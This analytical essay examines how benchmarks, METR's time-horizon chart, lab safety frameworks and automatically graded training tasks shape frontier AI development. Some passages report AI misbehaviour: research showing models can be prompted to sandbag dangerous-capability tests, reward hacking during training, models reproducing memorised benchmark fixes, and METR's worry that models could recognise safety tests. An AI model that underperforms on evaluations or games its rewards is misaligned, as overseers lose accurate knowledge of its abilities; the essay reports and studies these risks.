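Newspapers have made stronger claims. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". It adds that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the chart will keep climbing. But it gives no example of a lab that changed a budget or a training plan because of the chart.

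The order of events makes a large effect less likely, at least at first. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, in January 2025, two months before METR published the chart. The chart also can't have caused the six years of progress it first recorded, and growth seems to have already sped up in 2024. The chart could still have helped labs raise money since then.

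Moore's law shows how a trend like this can become a target. Chip makers planned their products around the expected doubling, because a company that fell behind it would probably fall behind its rivals too. AI labs may treat METR's curve the same way, but only their internal plans could confirm it.

The chart has also lost detail as it has spread. Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, writes that a metric gains popularity and loses precision when it becomes a meme. The newspaper article says people with opposite views use the chart, some to argue that human-level AI is close and others to warn of disaster.

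METR's trial of how much AI helps experienced programmers also made the news, but mainly because sceptics used it to argue that AI coding was hype. Labs can show investors a rising time horizon, but the uplift results so far have been awkward for them to explain.

### Safety frameworks

Most frontier labs have a safety framework, a written policy that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. In these frameworks, labs promise that certain test results will change what they do. They report the relevant results in system cards, long documents that accompany new models.

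The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

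Some of the thresholds concern autonomy, while others concern uplift, or how much a model helps people. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. In AI research, a model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

Anthropic's equivalent threshold concerns AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI tools speed up AI research. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April, in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version referred to AI "doubling the rate of progress". Under that wording, it shouldn't matter whether agents do the research alone or help people do it twice as fast.

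Labs still have a practical reason to rely on autonomy tests, because they can run one on a new model within days, while a change in the pace of research may take months to show up. A lab may therefore use an autonomy score to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold that concerns something broader.

The thresholds do have consequences. In 2026 OpenAI announced that, after tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Under OpenAI's rules, a model it treats as Critical must have safeguards during development. This is better evidence of a score changing a lab's plans than anything in a launch announcement. But it changes how the lab protects and releases a model, not which abilities the lab sets out to build.

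These tests also reverse the usual incentive, because a high score means extra cost and delay. Eriksson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and that a developer might understate a model's abilities to avoid regulation. They cite van der Weij and colleagues (2024), who showed that this is possible by prompting GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on harmless ones. The experiment does not show that any lab has done this.

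A score that suggests danger can also be good publicity. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was the second most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements. Its creators wanted to help researchers study how people can check answers when even experts struggle to do so. Baack and colleagues argue that a high score therefore suggests a model that humans can no longer oversee, which fits the story that a lab is building superhuman AI. Yet none of the 231 benchmarks in those announcements measured safety problems such as bias or vulnerability to malicious instructions.

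### Famous mathematical problems

In 2026, solving famous open problems in mathematics became another headline metric. People can recognize the achievement of solving a problem that has defeated mathematicians for a century without learning a scoring rule. In May, OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day, after a computer had checked every step.

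Such results affect how outsiders judge AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason he changed his mind and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) that companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms the field. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

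Goodhart's law applies to mathematics too. Solving a famous problem used to be a fair sign of understanding, because a human mathematician who solved one had usually learned something new about the subject and could teach it to others. It becomes a weaker sign if a machine can produce a correct proof that nobody understands.

Solved problems have advantages over ordinary benchmarks. A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that nobody has answered, and when a computer checks the proof, the model can't gain credit by charming voters. The result is also useful in itself, because other mathematicians can learn from it and build on it, even if an AI found it. In October, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

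Both sides can cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The original was 17 million lines of computer code, far too long for anyone to read. Five days later, a 76,000-line version appeared. That is still too long for most people to study closely, but the reduction suggests that understanding may follow a solution instead of having to come first.

A list of solved problems, though, has the same weakness as a launch announcement when used to compare labs. The lab chooses which successes to publish, and readers may never learn how many problems its model failed to solve.

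The list also gives little indication of how much a model did alone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A person and an AI produced the most famous result of the year together, but no one measured how much each contributed. According to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Anthropic lists Claude as the author of its mathematics papers and OpenAI signs as a company, while thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves credit for humans. A lab that wants to advertise its models' autonomy has an interest in how people settle that dispute.

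Anthropic and OpenAI clearly put effort into these mathematics problems, probably in part for the publicity. But labs would have a reason to work on mathematics even without outside attention, because it suits training on checkable tasks.

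## Why do automatically graded tasks become training material?

A lab can train a model on any task that a program can grade, so an automatically graded test can also become training material. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at labs and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, trace its rise to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

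### One round of training

Frontier labs don't publish their exact methods, but a well-known public one, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), shows the principle. The lab draws a task, such as a bug in a program, and has the model attempt it eight times. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A checking program then runs the repaired code and gives each attempt a 1 if it passes the tests and a 0 if it fails. What counts is how each mark compares with the rest of the group:

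advantage = mark − average mark of the group

Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The average mark is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Some versions also divide the advantages by the spread of the marks, which changes their size but not their sign. The training software then makes the words in the passing attempts more likely and the words in the failing ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage, and the lab draws another task.

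| Passes out of 8 | Average | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If every attempt fails or every attempt passes, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Labs therefore look for tasks the model sometimes solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight attempts has only a 15% chance of containing a success, while a group of 128 has a 92% chance.

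When an attempt passes, training gives every word in it the same credit, so it also reinforces any detours or tricks. A model fixing a bug might find the official repair in a later version of the project and copy it. Interviewees said this problem, known as reward hacking, was their main worry about the quality of training tasks.

The method cannot train a model on tasks that have no checker. No simple program can identify, for example, which of eight memos would most help a manager decide whether to close a shop. People could grade the memos, but slowly. GDPval's experts needed an average of 109 minutes per output, and at that rate, grading 64 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would take more than a million hours. Labs can instead have a second language model grade each attempt against a list of criteria. This allows training on more kinds of work, but the model being trained may learn to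 get high grades without doing the work well.

The same arithmetic can discourage a model from asking questions. Suppose a vague request has two possible meanings, and only one of them will pass the tests. In two of eight attempts, the model stops to ask the user which is right. In the other six it guesses, and three of those guesses are correct. If the training environment has no user to answer, both attempts that asked fail. The average score is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375, so relative to that average, asking gets −0.375 and guessing gets +0.125 on average. Even if the model can carry on after an unanswered question, the question uses up one of its limited steps.

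Adding a simulated user who answers questions reverses the result. Both attempts that asked now pass, the average rises to 0.625, and asking gets +0.375 while guessing gets −0.125. The algorithm hasn't changed, so whether the model learns to ask or to guess depends on what the lab puts in the environment.

### The market for practice tasks

A benchmark and a training environment have the same parts: a task, some tools and a checker. According to a METR publication, labs can train on anything a program can grade, so a gradable test that didn't overestimate real-world performance at all would have to be more realistic than the labs' own training environments, which is hard to achieve.

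Many companies now sell training environments. Barber and Denain describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal in which a model practises finding a flat, building a table or looking up growth rates. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and a detailed copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much.

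Total spending is less certain. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's spending at tens of millions a year and expected labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even that growth would leave Anthropic well short of $1 billion. But Wing counted only spending on suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and labs also build many of their own.

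Figures from 2026 are larger, but they cover more than environments. 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that labs' data budgets would pass $10 billion that year and that the best software tasks sold for more than $10,000 each. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* reports that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but it gives no separate figure for environments.

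Mercor, which supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models. 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to lawyers, doctors and other experts who assess models' answers. So labs still buy a great deal of human judgment, but Mercor is also moving into automatic checking. In July it bought Deeptune, a developer of training environments, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*.

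Spending on environments is small next to the cost of computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, even $1 billion a year on environments would equal about 2.5% of what it spends on computing and infrastructure. But the choice of tasks matters more than their price suggests, because it determines what the model learns from much of that computing.

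### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, shows how closely benchmark tasks and training tasks can resemble each other. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented it as a more reliable subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500. The model receives a description of the bug and the code as it was before the repair. Its solution must pass the tests that failed because of the bug, without breaking the tests that already passed.

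OpenAI wanted the benchmark partly for safety, because completing software tasks autonomously was then a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework. But other labs soon began reporting the score in their launch announcements, and suppliers began selling training tasks in the same format. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments had moved on from simple SWE-bench-style tasks, which have the same two kinds of test, to ones that include the other tools programmers use. The company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

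Benchmarks therefore gave suppliers a template. This is weaker evidence that benchmarks set the direction of training, because programmers were using automatic tests long before SWE-bench, and anyone who wanted to train a coding model would probably have thought of using such tests.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after the best result had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the tests were bad. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Those 82 problems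 are 16% of the full set. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest score a model could fairly get was about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

The other reason is that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting from a later release of the software. The tests required that setting, but the problem description did not.

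Memorising a repair raises a model's score without making it better at fixing bugs, but practising on similar bugs may improve that ability. OpenAI's audit doesn't show how much each contributed to the rising scores.

OpenAI recommended replacing the flawed SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems that models solve alone, so labs still compete on the same kind of ability. OpenAI also praised GDPval for using private tasks and human graders, but noted that this takes many resources. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) likewise suggests accepting work that is hard to grade, for instance by entering AI papers for conference prizes that people already judge.

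### Which jobs have benchmarks?

Programming is heavily over-represented in tests of AI agents. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared 43 agent benchmarks with the American labour market. The researchers sampled about 10,300 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and had a language model match each sampled task to a US government catalogue of occupations and skills. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

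*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article about the study, gives the counts for three fields. The last column shows the number of examples per worker.

| Field | Benchmark examples | US workers | Examples per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 | 5.2 million | 1,658 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11 million | 61 |

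By this count, computing has about 27 times as many examples per worker as management. The imbalance may be greater, since the paper puts management's share of the examples at 1.4%, while the count in the table implies 3.5%. The paper also puts computing at 7.6% of US employment, but that is probably its share of work done on computers, because its 5.2 million workers are closer to 3% of everyone employed.

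Some fields lack benchmarks even though most of their work is done on a computer. Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, but only 0.3% of the benchmark examples involve legal work. They argue that researchers favour convenient fields, where tasks are easy to state and a program can verify the result. Convenience could also explain why the benchmarks barely test interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs. GDPval, which relies on human graders, covers more of the skills than any other benchmark and ties for the widest range of fields.

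The study shows a pattern but doesn't test what caused it, and customer demand could also explain it. According to the SemiAnalysis discussion that 许 relays, coding brings in more than 70% of frontier labs' revenue from selling direct access to their models. Labs might have concentrated on coding for that reason alone. But coding may also sell so well because it was the easiest skill to train.

### Losing track in conversation

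If models mostly practise on complete instructions, they might struggle when a person explains a task bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

One task is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the information about melting comes last. A model that answers before receiving that piece will say 3 hours, and then has to change its answer to the correct one, 5 hours.

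Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when models received a task in pieces than when they received it all at once. Rewording the tasks didn't explain the drop, because models that got all the pieces in a single message did 95% as well as with the original text. The models' best attempts were 16% worse, but consistency suffered more, with the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubling. They often answered too early, made assumptions about missing details, and then relied too much on their first answer.

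Two of the models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, were reasoning models, which labs train heavily with verifiable rewards. In conversation, they kept 64% and 61% of their single-message performance, and most of the others kept between 50% and 66%. The models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of this training, but the similar results suggest that it didn't teach them to handle conversation or make them much worse at it.

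The gap between single-message and multi-turn accuracy has since narrowed unevenly. When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onwards, the average accuracy loss was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the original tasks and tested eight models, including several newer ones. Average accuracy was 91.7% with a single message and 55.4% over several turns.

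| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several turns | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Mathematics | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Using software tools | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |

In the database results, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% over several turns even though they differ greatly in strength, so something in the test may be capping the score. The study also found that average accuracy fell by another 8 percentage points when the simulated user suggested a change and then rejected it.

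Two November 2026 papers, *TurnFlow* and *ToolTurns*, tested agents in longer exchanges. *TurnFlow* took cases that models consistently failed over several turns and put all the information for each into one prompt, which made a substantial proportion solvable. In *ToolTurns*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But *ToolTurns* cautions that its automatic judge isn't given the evidence from earlier turns, which may account for some of the drop. Models clearly still do worse over several turns in some settings, though the size of the gap differs between these tests.

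### Can training fix this?

In an earlier experiment, *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) changed the reward to cover the whole conversation. They argued that standard training from human feedback rewards a model for its next reply, which favours an immediate answer over a useful question. Their method simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply, then scores the result for task success and how engaging the conversation was, with a penalty for length.

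The new training was applied to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Working with a simulated user, the original model solved 11% of hard mathematics problems, or 12.5% when told to ask questions. The trained model solved 16.5%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, those using the trained version were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. That is a speed-up of about 1.12 times over using an assistant without the training, not over working without AI.

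The experiment shows that the choice of reward can affect how much a model helps a person. It is only indirect evidence about verifiable rewards, since the problem it found is in an older method with no automatic checker. But both approaches can discourage a model from asking the user questions if they reward it before the user's answer could prove useful.

More recent work suggests that models already have the ability to handle tasks split across several messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to respond to a split-up task as they would to the complete version. On mathematics, this closed 75–100% of the gap between the two and left single-message performance largely intact. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) had argued that larger models and better training could not close the gap alone, because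 what users write is ambiguous. That now looks too pessimistic for benchmark conversations, in which the user eventually supplies every detail, but it may still hold for real conversations.

Labs have practical reasons to start with solo tasks. As *Found in Conversation* explains, a single score at the end of a long conversation doesn't show which reply helped, and longer conversations take more computation to simulate. On this view, labs train first on the tasks that are easiest to train on, and the skills then spread to other work. According to the article on the benchmark study, software engineering is "an incubator" for agents in other fields, and Wang and colleagues accept that better programming could speed up many kinds of work.

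The evidence that training on automatically graded tasks improves other abilities is mixed. In METR's tests, newer models did improve at designing evaluations, which no program can grade. The newest models also handle conversation best in coding, where labs have trained models most heavily. But the same models still did badly with tools and databases, and a supplier told Barber and Denain that practice on mathematics doesn't transfer very well to other abilities. Labs may also have trained models directly on conversations about coding, since many people use coding assistants over long sessions. The published results can't separate the effects of such training from improvements carried over from graded tasks.

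Labs can make collaboration gradable by putting a simulated user in the environment, and Barber and Denain found growing interest in this approach. It needn't be expensive. Laban and colleagues estimate that all their simulations cost about $5,000. Making the simulated user realistic is harder. Laban and colleagues' simulated user always provided the missing details and rarely behaved unexpectedly, so a model trained with such a user might learn habits that don't help real people. Of the training experiments here, only CollabLLM's included a trial with human users.

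## Would labs be building autonomous agents without these metrics?

Automatic grading helps explain how labs train autonomous agents, but not why they want them. Labs may be trying to raise the scores that outsiders watch, or they may have other reasons that don't depend on those scores. People who blame the metrics often cite the computer chip industry, where leading figures say a published trend set the pace of progress.

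### Moore's law as a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he later slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and it became one of the industry's driving principles. Carver Mead, who named Moore's law, presented Moore's plots to universities, companies and the military. According to Bits&Chips, the prediction eventually became "a dictate setting a target pace".

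Each chip maker expected its rivals to keep pace with Moore's law, so it spent whatever it needed to reach the next generation on time. From the 1990s, an industry roadmap listed what each new generation would require, which let equipment suppliers prepare for the same dates. The trend continued partly because everyone had planned for it. Moore said in 2000 that "everybody invests to move at least as fast as that curve suggests". Mead said in 1992 that the law was really about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe".

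The same delay leaves a company further behind on a steeper curve. When the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, a chip maker six months late has about 16% fewer components on its chips than its rivals. METR's recent figure for time horizons is a doubling roughly every four months, and at that rate the models of a lab six months late have a time horizon only about a third as long as the leader's. If labs do treat METR's curve as a schedule, they are under much more pressure than chip makers were.

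The account of Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy may be too neat, though. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* agrees with it but points out that the law's meaning has changed repeatedly. A prediction is easier to fulfil if people can revise it along the way. Mollick (2006) also found the glowing accounts of the law "curiously out of place" beside its actual performance.

### The dispute over METR's chart

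*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), a LessWrong essay from June, applies this argument to METR's time-horizon chart. The essay's author, who once made a task for METR's suite, thinks the chart both predicts and causes the growth of AI capabilities, and so probably increases the risk from AI. The chart can have this effect through investors, even if labs don't train on METR's tasks or aim for a higher score. Besides Sequoia's essay, the author cites an *Atlantic* article that uses the chart as evidence against an AI bubble, and quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who called the chart "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend".

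That last remark may have been partly a joke. *How to game the METR plot* also mentions roon where its author suspects that the chart has influenced large investments, so the two pieces partly rely on the same anecdote. That author admits to having "not been in any boardrooms".

A commenter replied to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* that METR published the chart on 19 March 2025. By then, labs had released the models that set the trend, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *47*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein said that his colleague Ben West drew the first version in December 2024. West used only that year's models and found a doubling time of four months. METR then added older models and got the famous figure of seven months. Rein said the four-month trend had predicted later models much better. The November 2026 estimate was 3.6 months.

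The time horizon grew about as fast before METR published the chart as it did afterwards. If labs had treated the seven-month doubling as their schedule, they would not have needed to go this fast. But a self-fulfilling prophecy would also produce steady growth, and nobody knows whether progress would have slowed without the chart.

The commenter's reply also covers only one metric. SWE-bench and other autonomy benchmarks were public before March 2025 and could have influenced the models that established the trend. The commenter also argues that scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's abilities and the computing power and data used to train it, hold regardless of what anyone wants. That is fair, but people still decide how much computing power to buy, and an encouraging chart can make it easier to raise the money.

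In a separate forum exchange, someone called METR's measure roughly the last benchmark they would want labs to optimise. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that AI companies already believed AI could soon speed up its own development and were openly aiming for it, and that publishing the trend informed policymakers and a public that had been unaware of this. The researcher added that METR had tried to limit the hype, for instance by not publishing a leaderboard, not colouring the points by company and keeping many tasks private.

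The researcher then described what we would see if the chart were mainly driving investment in self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models more agentic. Businesses would choose suppliers by time horizon, and labs' roadmaps would aim for, say, a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. The researcher also thought a time horizon is much harder to plan for than the next generation of chips. A chip maker can decide in advance how small to make its transistors, whereas a lab finds out a model's horizon by testing it.

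Another participant, apparently from a frontier lab, said that outsiders exaggerate how much labs care about benchmarks, since ordinary users don't know the scores. By this account, the lab's interest in long tasks had nothing to do with METR. Both participants have a stake in the answer, and the second overlooks investors and business customers, who are more likely to know the scores. The METR researcher's list is still useful because some of it can be checked.

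### OpenAI's dated targets

OpenAI has a roadmap of this sort. In a livestream on 28 October (OpenAI, 2025), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "one good way to think about progress" was to ask how long people would need for the tasks that models can do, and put the current figure at about five hours. OpenAI expected that figure to keep rising and was planning around it, aiming for AI "research interns" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "the core thrust of our research program", but warned that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before.

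This is the closest public parallel to what Moore described, since a lab expects a trend to continue and organises its work to match. OpenAI was thinking in time horizons, but its five-hour figure didn't come from METR, which had estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Pachocki pointed to models matching the best people in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics.

The table extends Pachocki's five hours at the two growth rates that METR had found.

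| Date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| September 2026 | 34 hours (about 4 working days) | 15 hours (about 2 working days) |
| March 2028 | 760 hours (about 4½ months of work) | 88 hours (about 2 weeks of work) |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. That is about what the trend implied. The match doesn't prove that OpenAI based its goal on the trend, especially since this definition appeared only when the goal was due.

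OpenAI judged its own success "according to our measurements", as Fortune (2026) also noted. The definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed. The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

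The goal also seems to have changed slightly. In October 2025 Pachocki wanted interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers", which is a form of uplift. The September definition describes which tasks the system can carry out. OpenAI reported that many staff had the impression that agents were speeding up research, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its counts of code and experiments. Even a lab that wanted uplift ended up defining success by completed tasks, probably because these are easier to check.

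### The wish to automate AI research

Labs wanted to automate AI research before METR's chart existed. The Information described an automated AI researcher as having been "the holy grail for companies like OpenAI for quite a while". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as a plan for "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. By his account, Anthropic says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company selling shares has reason to stress such a plan, but it probably wouldn't invent one for the sake of a benchmark.

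If this is the main motive, labs should put a lot of effort into agents for their own researchers and judge them with private tests, even if no outsider sees the scores. A lab that cared only about its public ranking would have little reason to do so. OpenAI reports that agent use by its median researcher rose from modest amounts in January to more than $600 a day at list prices by mid-August. By then, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This supports the strategic explanation but doesn't establish it, because researchers would also use good coding agents that OpenAI had built mainly to sell.

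Metrics still influence how a lab pursues such a goal. In a spring 2026 interview, published by The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said that mathematics benchmarks were a "North Star" for OpenAI's reasoning models. The models could solve simple problems but not olympiad ones, and this measurable gap made it "very obvious what we needed to do".

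Pachocki chose mathematics because answers are easy to check, problems can be arbitrarily hard, and the skill carries over to AI research. The benchmarks probably affected which abilities OpenAI worked on first, while the larger aim came from elsewhere. By the time of the interview, OpenAI was already moving away from mathematics as its guide and focusing more on how useful its next models would be in the real world.

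### Customers and coding agents

Customers also give labs a reason to build agents. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). Coding matters a great deal to this business. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users of the business version of Claude who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month on average. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher uses more than that per hour, assuming an eight-hour day.

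The comparison is rough because the companies differ and OpenAI's researchers aren't paying customers. But it suggests why a lab that charges by the amount of text its models process would want agents that run for hours. Several agents can work at once, and unlike a conversation, they don't stop when the person stops typing.

If commercial demand explains what labs build, they should follow paying customers even into fields without a famous benchmark, and be slow to build products for a famous benchmark if customers aren't interested. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, but Pachocki, in his interview, described coding products as secondary at OpenAI until a refocus shortly before he spoke. By then, coding tools had grown very rapidly and Anthropic had done well with its own. OpenAI's product plans seem to have followed demand more than its benchmark.

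Demand explains the research less well. Pachocki said most of OpenAI's research had "increasingly decoupled" from its short-term product strategy after ChatGPT's success. Labs have also worked on famous mathematical problems, which hardly anyone pays them to solve.

Revenue also doesn't show that customers want AI to work alone. A programmer might pay for an agent because it finishes jobs unaided or because it is pleasant to work with, and revenue figures don't distinguish between the two. OpenAI's own researchers often have to step in during longer tasks, so even enthusiastic users are still partly collaborating with the agent. Sales are better evidence for why labs concentrate on coding than for why they aim at autonomy.

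### Was autonomy simply the next thing to work?

Autonomy may also be a by-product of making models better in general. If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138 steps. Halving the error rate about doubles the length of task the agent can complete at the same odds, even if nobody has trained it on long tasks.

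Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this is only a sketch. Pachocki similarly said that horizons would lengthen even without much more reinforcement learning, because ordinary training makes models more consistent and teaches them what good unfinished work looks like.

This explanation predicts that time horizons would grow even in models whose developers had no time-horizon metric to aim at. The models from 2019 to early 2025 fit that prediction, which makes them the best evidence that METR's chart didn't start the trend. Rein told Filan that he had been "extremely skeptical" of plotting progress against time because labs' decisions seemed arbitrary. When the trend proved regular, he began to see it as closer to an economic model, in which competing firms keep putting in more resources.

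Technical ease can't fully explain why labs build autonomous agents, because other abilities were also within reach. CollabLLM made a small model a better writing partner by basing its training rewards on the whole conversation. How easy an ability seems to a lab also depends on the tasks and checkers the lab already has, and benchmarks such as SWE-bench gave suppliers a template for making these.

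### Why METR measures autonomy

METR chose to measure autonomy largely because of its dangers. Rein describes a future in which AI systems replace most human labour in AI research and progress speeds up greatly. One organisation could then gain great power, and its safety tests might stop working because the models understood how people were testing them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR wants to predict abilities that could lead to loss of control, and that its work should inform how companies and governments manage risk.

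Rein gave two further reasons for concentrating on software: success is easier to check automatically, and AI developers were already focusing on it. He called the second reason the "sketchiest" of the three, but it means the metric partly followed the labs' priorities. *How to game the METR plot* likewise says that the chart measures what labs are already working on, probably for other reasons.

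If evaluators choose tests based on risk rather than to flatter the labs, they should add tests of worrying abilities even when the labs' models do badly on them. METR's November 2026 update is consistent with this. Kinniment and colleagues present it as evidence about the acceleration of AI research, and it includes the evaluation-design task in which no model produced a usable result.

But labs and investors can use METR's results for their own purposes, whatever METR's motives. Moore's law also began as a description, and companies later planned around it. OpenAI wanted SWE-bench Verified partly for safety, but other labs ended up using it in their launch announcements.

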